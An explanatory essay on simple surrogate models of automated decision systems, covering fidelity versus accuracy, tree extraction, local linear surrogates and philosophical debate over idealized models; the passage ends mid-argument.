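# Simple Surrogate Models for Understanding and Acting on Automated Decisions

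## What is a surrogate model of an automated decision system?

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, so that people can see roughly how the complicated one behaves. Surrogates matter most where computers make, or help make, decisions about people. Banks, insurers, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models fitted to thousands of past cases, and many are too large for anyone to read. A surrogate is small enough to read, and is usually a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision.

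A surrogate model is a transparent model trained on the outputs of an opaque one, as Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) describe in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*. The opaque model is called the *target model*, and the person whose loan or bail depends on it is the *decision subject*. Training a surrogate requires only the target model's inputs and outputs, not access to its internal workings.

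### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose a bank uses a large machine-learning model to decide on loans. One thousand people apply, and the model rejects 300 of them. Suppose we also know which of the 1,000 would repay, although a real bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The model decided correctly for 900 applicants, accepting those who would repay and rejecting those who would not.

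An analyst proposes a one-rule surrogate that rejects applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of their income. On the same 1,000 applications, the surrogate matches the bank model's decision 850 times.

*Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, a surrogate's outputs match those of its target model. Here they match in 850 of 1,000 cases, so fidelity is 85%. *Accuracy* is how often a model's outputs match the true outcomes, and for the bank's model it is 90%. The surrogate's accuracy can't be calculated from these two percentages alone, because it also depends on which model was right in the 150 cases where they disagreed.

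There are only two possible decisions, so wherever the models differ, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the bank's model was right in 115 of the 150 disagreements and the surrogate in the other 35. The bank's model was right 900 times in all, so it was right in 900 − 115 = 785 of the 850 agreements. The surrogate was right in those same 785 cases, so it was right in 785 + 35 = 820 cases out of 1,000, or 82%.

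| | Bank's model right | Bank's model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate agrees | 785 (surrogate right) | 65 (surrogate wrong) | 850 |
| Surrogate disagrees | 115 (surrogate wrong) | 35 (surrogate right) | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The 35 is an assumption, and the surrogate's accuracy depends on it. If the bank's model is wrong in *w* of the disagreements, the surrogate is right 750 + 2*w* times. As *w* runs from 0 to 100, the surrogate's accuracy rises from 75% to 95% while its fidelity stays at 85%. Above *w* = 75, the surrogate predicts repayment better than the bank's model does. That would be surprising in practice, but the definitions allow it.

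"Trading away accuracy" for simplicity can therefore mean either of two losses. The rule has 15 percentage points less fidelity than a perfect copy of the bank's model, and it is 8 points less accurate than the bank's model at predicting repayment. An applicant who wants to know what the bank will decide is affected by the loss of fidelity but has little reason to mind the loss of accuracy. For her, the 65 cases in which both models are wrong even count in the rule's favour, because it correctly predicted the bank's mistaken decision. The loss of accuracy would matter to a bank that was considering replacing its model with the rule.

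Writers on surrogate models often don't distinguish between fidelity and accuracy. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) explicitly uses the two terms interchangeably to mean how well a surrogate matches the target model. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends a statistic called R² as a measure of the "accuracy" of a surrogate's approximation in *Annexe 3* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. R² suits models that output a score, and is the share of the variation in the target's scores that the surrogate reproduces. A surrogate advertised as "92% accurate" might therefore be good at predicting real outcomes, or only at predicting another model's outputs.

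### Why publishing the code is not enough

If the bank published its code, the system would no longer be secret, but most of the difficulty of understanding it would remain. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, most people's lack of the technical training to follow code, and machine learning itself, including the scale at which it has to run to be useful.

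That last kind is a problem for experts too. The program that runs a neural network can be short, since it mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. The training process, not a programmer, sets the numbers that determine the outcome of an application. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that there can be millions of these interdependent variables, and that it is extremely hard to convey them to a lay person in a usable form. An engineer could check every multiplication and still be unable to explain why the bank refused this applicant. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), the philosopher Andrés Páez borrows a fitting definition from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, under which a process is essentially opaque to someone if, given the kind of creature they are, they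 cannot know all of its relevant elements.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) illustrates both the secrecy of automated decisions and the difficulty of understanding them. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit firm claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula behind her score. The Court held that a complex formula on its own would not give her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that EU data protection law requires.

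### Global and local surrogates

The debt rule is a *global* surrogate because it imitates the target model over all applicants. A *local* surrogate imitates the target only near a single case. For example, the debt rule wrongly predicts approval for an applicant who owes 30% of her income but whom the bank rejects. A local surrogate, fitted to imaginary applicants who closely resemble her, might show that the model's decision for people in her position depends on missed payments. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites LIME as a tool that fits a simple model around one prediction, and Microsoft's MimicExplainer as one that approximates a whole model.

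A local surrogate can achieve high fidelity more easily, because a small region of a complicated model is usually simpler than the whole. But it has lower coverage, Poyiadzi and colleagues' term for how widely a surrogate applies, so one that is nearly perfect for one applicant may be of no use for the next. They also found that the choice of region can reverse an explanation. They trained a neural network on a standard toy dataset and fitted simple linear surrogates to regions of different sizes around the same case. The first feature counted in favour of the outcome in the widest region but against it in narrower ones.

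Global surrogates fail in the opposite way. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that they can hide distinct regimes in the target's behaviour. If the bank's model in effect judges the self-employed and salaried staff by different standards, a single debt threshold will not capture the difference, and the overall fidelity of 85% will not reveal it. The rule might match the bank's model for 95% of the salaried applicants and for barely half of the self-employed.

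### Two things that look like surrogates

The rule "reject if debt exceeds 40% of income" could also be the bank's actual policy. It would then be a simple model that makes the decisions itself, and fidelity would not apply because there would be no second model for it to match. Its accuracy would still be 82%. An applicant whose debts were under 40% of her income could be certain of getting the loan.

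*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes a simple decision model, which learns from real outcomes (here, who repaid), from a surrogate, which learns from the target model's predictions, whether or not they are correct. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes hybrid systems in which a readable rule set decides some cases and a complex model decides the rest. Zhu and colleagues advise a bank that keeps its complex model to disclose the cases in which the explanatory model is unreliable. They add that a readable decision model is preferable wherever it can both make the decisions and explain them.

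Engineers also use the word "surrogate" for a fast model trained to predict the output of a slow simulation. Simulating the airflow over a wing, for example, takes a great deal of computing, so they explore designs with the faster model instead. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes this kind of emulator from the simplified, readable proxy used in explainable machine learning. An emulator may itself be a neural network, and according to the paper, emulators often make the simulation's opacity worse. Similarly, engineers sometimes compress a large neural network into a smaller one that runs faster but that people still can't read. A surrogate in the explanatory sense has to be a model people can follow, and being small is not enough.

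### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A *counterfactual explanation* states a change in a person's data that would have led to a different decision. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000, and would have offered it if the applicant had earned £45,000. The other facts about the applicant stay the same, and the ideal explanation changes as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better one next time.

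Counterfactuals can be found without a surrogate, by varying the application and resubmitting it to the target model until the decision changes. But a surrogate provides them for everyone at once. An applicant with debts at 46% of her income can see from the rule that she would have been approved at 40%. The bank's model would have approved her only if it agrees with the rule about her altered application, and 85% fidelity on the original 1,000 applications does not guarantee that.

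A counterfactual can also be true but useless, as when an applicant would have got the loan had she been ten years older. *Recourse* is a stronger notion, meaning a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision through actions open to them. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) defines it as the ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model, and notes that a person without recourse will keep being refused as long as the model is in use. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) collects several overlapping definitions and concludes that a rejected applicant needs to know why the bank said no and what to do about it. Some lenders already tell applicants what to do. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites a programme for Apple's credit card that gives rejected applicants personal steps such as paying on time, reducing card debt or settling overdue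 balances.

### Páez's thesis

Páez calls the simplest global surrogates *toy surrogate models*, after scientific toy models such as Boyle's law for gases, which are very crude but still informative. His thesis is that the user's purpose determines how complex a surrogate should be. A very simple surrogate is justified, "even if accuracy is partially sacrificed", if it lets a person understand the target model well enough to use it or to improve their chances of a different decision. This claim needs a defence because philosophers disagree about whether a partly false picture can give understanding at all.

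Páez requires that a toy surrogate approximate the target model's performance to a reasonable degree, and that user studies confirm that people can interpret it. This also leaves "accuracy" ambiguous, since it can mean fidelity to the target model or success at predicting outcomes. Only one of his three examples is a surrogate in the strict sense, a decision tree that its developers extracted from a complex model of diabetes risk and tested for fidelity. The other two are a rule list for stroke risk and a checklist for releasing defendants before trial. Their developers trained them directly on data and compared their predictions with those of complex models, so they are simple models that could make the decisions themselves. The checklist used two facts about each defendant and predicted about as well as complex models trained on 64, but it had no target model to imitate, so this result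 doesn't measure fidelity. It supports using simple models to make decisions, but is weaker evidence that people can safely rely on an imperfect imitation of a complex model.

Páez also argues that a toy surrogate works only if the model's input features stand for things that its users recognise in their own surroundings. Debt, income and missed payments easily meet this condition. But suppose the bank's model first condensed each applicant's payment history into 200 unnamed numbers. The rule "reject if number 17 exceeds 0.4" would be as short as the debt rule and might well have higher fidelity, but the applicant could do nothing with it.

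## How is a simple surrogate built, and how much fidelity does it lose?

Building a surrogate means choosing one model from a family of readable ones, such as all rule lists with at most 20 rules. The analyst wants a model that is short and that rarely disagrees with the target, and these aims conflict. The general objective in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* puts both into one sum. If *h* is the target model, the analyst picks the surrogate *g* that minimises

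*L*(*g*, *h*) + λ*R*(*g*)

where *L* measures how much the outputs of *g* and *h* differ, *R* measures the complexity of *g*, and λ is the price of complexity. *R* might count the rules in a list, the features it uses, or the depth of a tree, meaning the longest chain of questions before a decision. True outcomes appear nowhere in the formula, because the aim is fidelity and not accuracy.

Suppose an analyst has four candidate rule lists for the bank's 1,000 loan applications, and takes *L* to be the number of disagreements and *R* the number of rules. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

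| Rules | Disagreements | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 3 | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150.5 | 153 | 160 | **190** |
| 3 | 90 | 91.5 | 99 | **120** | 210 |
| 8 | 60 | 64 | **84** | 140 | 380 |
| 20 | 48 | **58** | 108 | 248 | 848 |

Here λ is the number of disagreements an extra rule must remove to be worth including. At λ = 10, the five extra rules in an eight-rule list would have to remove 50 disagreements. They remove only 30, so the three-rule list is better.

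The mathematics does not determine λ. Páez's thesis amounts to the claim that λ should depend on what the user needs the surrogate for, and that it should be high for a lay person. The choice of *R* matters too. Three rules that use nine facts about an applicant incur a small penalty if *R* counts rules and a large one if it counts features.

### Extracting a tree

The obvious way to build a surrogate tree is to fit an ordinary decision tree to the target model's decisions on existing records. But each question in the tree splits the records further, so the deeper branches soon have too few to support another question. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, avoided this shortage by generating artificial records, which the target model can label as easily as real ones.

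Their main example is the diabetes tree that Páez cites. The tree approximates a random forest, which classified patients as high or low risk by taking a vote among many decision trees. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a working paper by Bastani, Bastani and Kim on the same problem, says the data covered 578 patients with 382 features each, mostly past diagnoses and medications. About 405 of the patients were available for training, so a tree that divided them evenly would have about 25 in each branch after four questions.

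The extraction works as follows.

1. Fit a statistical description to the training records. Bastani and colleagues used a mixture of bell curves, from which a computer can draw artificial patients.
2. Start with a tree that has no questions and gives everyone the target model's most common answer.
3. At each branch end, draw new artificial patients who satisfy every condition on the path to it (1,000 per node in the diabetes study), and run the target model on them to get their labels.
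4. Try each feature and threshold as the next question, and score how well it separates the patients with different labels.
5. Add the question with the highest score anywhere in the tree. Repeat from step 3 for the two new branches, until the tree reaches its size limit or no question helps.

The score in step 4 is the fall in *Gini impurity*, a measure of how mixed a branch is. If a share *p* of its patients have the high-risk label, the impurity is 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)². A branch with 40% high-risk patients therefore has an impurity of 0.48. Suppose a question about cholesterol splits this branch into equal halves with 10% and 70% high-risk patients. Their impurities are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30, so the question reduces impurity by 0.18. The 2017 paper then multiplies this reduction by the share of all patients who reach the branch.

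Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of artificial patients grows, the extracted tree converges on the tree that the same procedure would grow with unlimited data. Enough artificial patients therefore make sampling error negligible, but the tree may still disagree with the forest, which a small tree may be unable to describe. The result also depends on how realistic the artificial patients are. Within each bell curve the features vary independently, whereas real diagnoses often occur together.

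### The fidelity of the diabetes tree

The largest diabetes tree has 31 nodes, made up of 15 questions and 16 end points. The first question is whether the patient is over 50. If not, the prediction is low risk, and if so, the next question is about high cholesterol. The table gives the fidelity that Bastani and colleagues measured for trees of four sizes. CART is the standard algorithm for growing a tree from existing records. The born-again method, from 1996, also uses the forest to label artificial inputs but samples them less efficiently.

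| Nodes | Extracted tree | CART tree | Born-again tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.164 |
| 15 | 0.209 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| 23 | 0.278 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| 31 | 0.308 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The extracted tree does best at every size, and with 23 or more nodes it also beats a rule list fitted to the forest's labels, which scored 0.246. In the objective above, with *L* as one minus fidelity and *R* as the number of nodes, no value of λ would select the 15-node tree. Going from 7 nodes to 15 adds 0.033 to fidelity, and going from 15 to 23 adds 0.069. Both steps add eight nodes, so any λ small enough to favor 15 nodes over 7 also favors 23 over 15. An analyst who wants a 15-node tree has to impose a size limit instead.

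These fidelities are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. The F1 score is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b*), where *a* is the number of patients whom both models label high-risk and *b* the number whom only one does. A score of 0.31 is low. If the forest and the tree each labelled 100 of 1,000 patients high-risk, it would mean that they had only 31 of those patients in common. They would disagree about 138 patients and agree on the other 86%, about as often as the debt rule agrees with the bank's model. A surrogate that labelled everybody low-risk would agree with the forest on 90% and have an F1 of 0.

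The working paper measures fidelity by a third statistic, AUROC, which is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random patient whom the forest labels high-risk above a random one whom it labels low-risk. Guessing would score 0.5. The extracted tree scored 0.94, while a rule list and an ordinary tree scored 0.87 or less. Páez requires a toy surrogate to approximate its target "to a reasonable degree", but whether this tree does so depends heavily on the statistic. AUROC measures how well the tree ranks patients, but a patient who reads a yes-or-no answer off the tree needs it to match the forest's answer, and for high-risk patients it often won't.

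The tree still helped expose a fault in the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classed those with a nail fungus or abdominal pain as low-risk. Three physicians found this odd, since neither condition protects against diabetes. They suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who would have treated the early warning signs. Records from 375 other healthcare providers fitted this explanation, as diabetes was more common among such patients if they had not had a visit in the past year. Bastani and colleagues also confirmed that the forest had the same pattern.

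Fidelity was much higher for simpler targets. One was a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart using four measurements. The extracted tree's fidelity to it rose from 0.752 with 3 nodes to 0.936 with 15. A CART tree's fidelity peaked at 0.827 with 7 nodes and fell to 0.812 with 15, so adding nodes without adding data made the imitation worse. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, also extracted a 31-node tree from a neural network that identified the origin of wines from 13 features. The tree had an F1 of 0.913 against the network's answers but only 0.755 against the true origins, partly because the network's own F1 was 0.795.

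### Local linear surrogates

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the target model only near a single case. To explain one applicant's rejection, it generates many variations on her data and runs the target model on each. It then fits a linear formula with a few features to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to her actual data. In that formula, her approval score might fall by nine points for each missed payment and by one point for each extra percentage point of debt. The objective is the same as before, except that *L* counts disagreement mainly near her case.

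The bank would need 300 such formulas, one for each rejected applicant. Bastani and colleagues object that someone looking for defects in a model would have to check many of these explanations one at a time and would still have no overview.

Measuring the fidelity of a local surrogate requires choosing a region around the case. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 artificial inputs within a fixed radius of the case and takes the root-mean-square difference between the surrogate's predicted probabilities and the original model's. A result of 0.05 would mean the predictions typically differ by about five percentage points within that radius.

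*ReasonX* (2026) compares global and local surrogate trees at increasing depth limits. The number of end points in the global trees grew exponentially, while the local trees stayed considerably smaller and still had high fidelity. Each extra level can double the number of end points, so a tree can have up to 32 at depth five and 1,024 at depth ten. According to Bastani and colleagues' working paper, users struggled with trees that had more than 32.

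This advantage shrinks when the target is complicated enough. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) plots local fidelity on five data sets as layers are added to the target, a neural network. The fidelity of LIME's linear formula fell quickly. The fidelity of an ordinary decision tree fitted to the same neighbourhood levelled off or fell once the network had two or three layers. A "neural" decision tree stayed much closer to the target, but its splits are soft, so a case can go partly down both branches. This makes the tree harder to read as a flowchart, so it gains some of its fidelity by being less simple.

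Some surrogates fall between one global rule and a separate formula for each person. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms that divide the inputs into regions and fit a simple additive formula in each. A bank could have one formula for salaried applicants and another for the self-employed. *DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) combines the weighted votes of stumps, which are trees with a single question each. A stump that is wrong 20% of the time gets a weight of about 1.39, and one that is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.41. Adding stumps can raise fidelity but lengthens the explanation. Each stump is easier to read than a whole tree, but the reader has to add up all the weighted votes instead of following one path.

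### The best tree of a given size

Tree extraction is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next question without looking further ahead, and this can produce a tree with low fidelity. Suppose a bank's model approves salaried renters and self-employed homeowners and rejects everyone else, and that all four groups are the same size. A question about either employment or housing leaves half of each branch approved. With exact probabilities, neither question reduces impurity, so the procedure stops with no questions and a fidelity of 50%. A tree with three questions (employment, then housing on either side) would copy the model perfectly. The convergence proof doesn't rule out this failure, because it concerns the greedy tree.

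Exact methods instead search for the best tree of a given size. They can't try every tree because there are too many. With 382 yes-or-no features, there are about 55 million ways to fill a tree with two levels of questions, and about 10¹⁸ ways to fill one with three. Branch-and-bound algorithms avoid checking most trees individually by considering them in groups, such as all those with the same first question. They calculate the least disagreement that any tree in the group could have, and discard the group if they have already found a tree with less.

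Researchers developed these solvers to fit trees to true outcomes, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that an analyst can fit a tree to the target model's decisions instead and get an optimal surrogate. Speed is the main obstacle, although general-purpose solvers for such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) cuts the run time by further orders of magnitude by using a complex model to guess which thresholds to consider, how large the tree should be and how much error is unavoidable. That paper's trees predict outcomes, but the technique applies to any branch-and-bound search for a tree.

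### The cost of a perfect copy

An analyst could also require the surrogate to agree with the model on every input, however large the surrogate becomes. This is always possible for a random forest, because its output can change only at the thresholds in its trees. These thresholds divide the possible inputs into boxes, and everyone in the same box gets the same answer. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) constructs the smallest single tree that matches a forest on every possible input, unlike the 1996 method of the same name, which only approximates.

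The algorithm then calculates how deep a tree each rectangular block of boxes needs. A block with the same answer throughout needs no questions. Any other block needs one question to split it in two, plus the depth of whichever part needs the deeper tree, and the algorithm looks for the split that minimizes this total. The number of blocks grows very fast. Ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion boxes and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ blocks, so the algorithm uses bounds to skip most of them.

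Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard. If a bank published a tree and claimed it was a perfect copy, a regulator might be unable to confirm this in a reasonable time.

The copy can also be large. Its depth can reach the sum of the depths of the forest's trees, so ten trees with three levels each could require a chain of 30 questions. Vidal and colleagues note that copies usually reach this limit only in contrived examples, and they found provably smallest trees for many practical data sets. But the smallest exact tree may still be too big for a lay reader, and any smaller tree would not be exact. Vidal and colleagues consider exact copies of neural networks typically unattainable.

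One compromise is to require exact agreement only on plausible inputs. An applicant isn't harmed if the surrogate is wrong about 19-year-olds with 30 years of employment. Another option is to train the original model to be easier to imitate. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) penalizes a neural network during training for being hard to imitate with small decision trees, one for each region of the inputs. The trees matched the networks on 89% of examples on average. A heavier penalty brought fidelity close to 100% but made the networks less accurate, so the people subject to the decisions would get better explanations but more mistaken decisions.

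### What average fidelity hides

Most of these figures are averages over many cases, and disagreements tend to cluster. One reason is how tree extraction scores questions. Suppose again that the bank's model judges the self-employed by a separate standard, and that they make up 5% of applicants. With two possible decisions, impurity is at most 0.5, so even a question that sorted the self-employed perfectly would score at most 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. A question that slightly improved the sorting of everyone else could easily score more. If the tree must be small, it may never include a question about the self-employed.

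Trends can also reverse within a subgroup, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns about for global models in general. In the diabetes records, abdominal pain had almost no correlation with high risk across all patients (+0.008), but the correlation was −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. A surrogate with one fixed weight per feature for all patients would miss this, but the tree captured it because it had already separated out that group.

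Disagreements are also more common near the decision boundary, where a small difference between two models is enough to change the decision. Suppose 200 of the bank's 1,000 applicants have debts between 35% and 45% of their income, close to the rule's threshold of 40%, and 90 of the rule's 150 disagreements concern them. Fidelity is then 55% in this band and 92.5% outside it, although it is still 85% overall. People in this band are also the most likely to act on the rule, since a small reduction in debt would take them across the threshold.

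An analyst can find such failures by calculating fidelity separately for each subgroup, for approvals and rejections, and for cases near the threshold. Small test sets make this difficult. The diabetes study had about 170 test patients, of whom perhaps 20 had diabetes, so fidelity for any subgroup would be calculated from only a handful of people. But because measuring fidelity, unlike accuracy, doesn't require true outcomes, the analyst can generate thousands of artificial self-employed applicants and compare the two models' decisions, provided that the artificial applicants resemble real ones.

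Testing the conclusions people will draw from a surrogate is also useful. Bastani and colleagues took four questions about diabetes risk, such as whether giving up smoking would lower the predicted risk for a certain group, and worked out the answers directly from the forest. The tree matched the forest's answers on all four questions, and the rule list matched on three. Four questions are very few, but this kind of test is closer to what a decision subject needs than an overall percentage.

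A surrogate can also show an analyst where to examine the target more closely. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from ten random forests that predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale. Gender appeared in seven of the trees, always below the questions about other grades and past failures. They then used the forests' predictions to measure the gap between male and female students in the branches where gender appeared. In one case, a branch with 39% of the students accounted for 67% of the forest's overall gender gap. Someone who read only the other three trees, where gender was absent, could easily have concluded that there was no gap, but the forests behind them still predicted grades for male and female students that differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points on average.

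## Can a surrogate that is sometimes wrong still give understanding?

The debt rule gives the wrong answer for 150 of the bank's 1,000 applicants, and even when its answer is right, it works nothing like the bank's model. Páez still thinks such a rule can help an applicant understand the model. Like most defenders of surrogates, he starts from the fact that scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false.

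### The argument from science

The ideal gas law relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of a gas by the equation *PV* = *nRT*, where *n* is the amount of gas and *R* is a constant. It assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No real gas meets either assumption, and the van der Waals equation corrects for both. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 25°C in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures within half a percent of each other. In a quarter-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 99 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 61 bar.

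Philosophers call a deliberate distortion or omission that serves a purpose in a model an *idealization*. An idealization can make calculation easier, but it can also bring out something true. Sullivan (2024) describes an example in *SIDEs*, a paper on how to tell good simplifications from deceptive ones. Physicists can make the gas law as accurate as they like by adding terms that describe the interactions between molecules in more and more detail. At low pressure and high temperature these terms nearly vanish, so setting them to zero highlights the fact that the interactions hardly affect the pressure in those conditions. The full series is more accurate but makes this harder to see.

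Other idealizations distort things that do matter. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) takes an example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has found blood will regurgitate some for one that hasn't. Biologists use a repeated game to explain how this habit could evolve. In the game, bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction both affect how a trait spreads, and the biologists leave them out because those effects would obscure the benefit of returning favours.

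A reader of such a model has to know which of its conclusions apply to the world. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which pieces on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them. The board ends up segregated even when the pieces have only a mild preference. The model leaves out the moving costs and institutional racism of real cities, so the safer conclusion is that a real city whose residents have such preferences is susceptible to segregation, not that it is bound to become segregated.

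The debt rule needs the same kind of translation. Under the rule, debts above 40% of income guarantee rejection, but an applicant should conclude only that high debt makes the bank more likely to reject an application.

### How much of a model has to be true?

Some philosophers doubt that this amounts to understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig and Kareem Khalifa hold that a model gives genuine understanding only if it is mostly true of its subject. In Kvanvig's view, as Páez reports it, idealized models provide understanding only "in an honorific sense". Catherine Elgin replies that a model need only be "true enough", and that how true it must be depends on the context. Potochnik holds that the falsehood itself contributes to understanding, as in the bat model. Páez sides with Elgin, having already argued in 2019 that the demand for strictly true explanations cannot be met for many machine-learning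 models.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. As Fleisher points out, philosophers generally agree that people can gain understanding from idealized models, but disagree about how. Someone who thinks understanding requires truth can say that a physics student understands the truth that interactions hardly matter at low pressure, and that the false assumption only helped her see it. Both camps could therefore accept that an applicant has gained understanding if she believes that debt strongly influences the bank's model and that the model's answer often changes at around 40%.

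Elgin and Kvanvig disagree about an applicant who takes the rule at face value. On Elgin's view, "debts over 40% mean rejection" could be true enough for deciding whether to pay off a credit card, but not nearly true enough for suing the bank. On Kvanvig's view, the applicant has a rule of thumb but doesn't yet understand the model. For the applicant, whether this is called understanding matters less than whether she knows that the rule is approximate and for whom it tends to fail.

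*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) sets a stricter standard, borrowed from constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory has to fit everything people have observed but need not correctly describe what lies behind it. A surrogate may then work quite differently from its target, but it must reproduce every recorded decision. Few simple surrogates could do this. The 20-rule list in the earlier example gave a different decision from the bank's model 48 times. The ideal gas law, which the argument from science begins with, would also fail because it conflicts with measurements at high pressure.

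Even a perfect surrogate would describe only the bank's model, not the borrowers. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, note that testing a model against outcomes shows whether its predictions come true, and testing an explanation against the model shows whether it describes the model correctly. Neither test, however good the score, shows whether the model reaches its predictions by the same process that produces the outcomes.

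The diabetes tree, for example, classed certain older patients with a nail fungus as low-risk. The forest did too, but a patient who concluded that the fungus protected her would still have been wrong. Oh and Jin conclude that an explanation of an accurate model can suggest hypotheses about the world, but only outside evidence can confirm them.

### Fleisher's defence of explanation models

Critics of explanation models say that they offer only rationalizations, meaning plausible stories that may have nothing to do with how the target reached its decision. Babic and colleagues, writing about health care in 2021, called the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher reconstructs their objection as an argument with three premises:

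1. An explanation model computes a different function from the model it explains.
2. It sometimes gives different answers.
3. A model with both of these features probably can't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. He notes that nobody would need the opaque model if a readable one always matched it. He rejects the third because it would also rule out the ideal gas law, which misdescribes how molecules behave and gives wrong pressures in some conditions. On his account, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and she can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in which changing one thing changes another, and it can have exceptions.

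Fleisher looks for three signs that a false model is a good idealization, and finds them all in LIME, the method that fits a simple formula around a single case. LIME *simplifies*, since a person could work through its formula with pen and paper. It *flags* what doesn't matter by setting the influence of minor features to zero. In one case, LIME showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background. And it *focuses* on the effect of small changes to an applicant's data, which are the changes she is most likely to be able to make. Fleisher treats these signs as evidence, not proof. Anyone can invent a simple false model, so an explanation model must also predict its target well.

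I think flagging is the weakest part of the analogy when the reader is a lay person. Flagging works in physics because the falsehood is obvious. Physicists know that molecules interact, so when they see the interactions set to zero, they realize that the interactions make little difference. The debt rule doesn't mention missed payments, and an applicant can't tell whether that is because missed payments hardly affect the bank's model or because the analyst wanted a shorter rule. Sullivan makes the related point that the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because the people who use it know enough physics to see where it idealizes.

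Experts may have a similar problem. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, observe that economists and physicists choose what to leave out of their models, so they have a reasonable idea of when the omissions will matter. Nobody has an independent view of what a neural network is doing, or therefore knows when a surrogate's omissions might matter. Fleisher answers that scientists have no view of bat evolution or the climate that is independent of models either. They trust models that predict well and have other virtues, and he thinks people should judge explanation models in the same way.

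This answer is better for surrogates than for bats in one respect, because an analyst can test the bank's model on thousands of invented applicants to find out where the debt rule fails, whereas a biologist can't rerun evolution. These tests help the applicant only if someone runs them and tells her the result.

Fleisher admits that current methods may often fall short. For example, LIME and SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among its features, can disagree about which features matter most. He claims only that there is no objection in principle. He also sets a higher standard for explanations that are supposed to justify a decision. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low, that must be the actual reason. This seriously limits the debt rule, which could give an applicant a roughly correct picture of the bank's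 model in general and still give a false reason for her own rejection.

### Páez's argument from use

Páez also thinks that false models can give understanding, but he doubts that toy surrogates fit either of the two standard kinds of idealization.

A *Galilean* idealization simplifies a problem that is too hard to calculate, and scientists expect to restore the missing detail as computers and mathematics improve. Toy surrogates also simplify for practical reasons, but the obstacle is the reader's capacity rather than the mathematics, since computers already run the full model. An analyst can add a few rules to a surrogate, but if she kept adding them, she would end up with the model she was trying to explain. Páez concludes that toy surrogates aren't Galilean, because nobody will ever restore the detail.

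An *Aristotelian* idealization keeps only the factors that really bring about the phenomenon. What remains has to be true, and in a given context only one answer about which factors make a difference is correct. Páez argues that surrogates can't meet this condition because many different ones can fit the same target equally well. He quotes a remark by the stroke-risk rule list's developers. They were describing models trained on real outcomes, but the same thing happens with surrogates.

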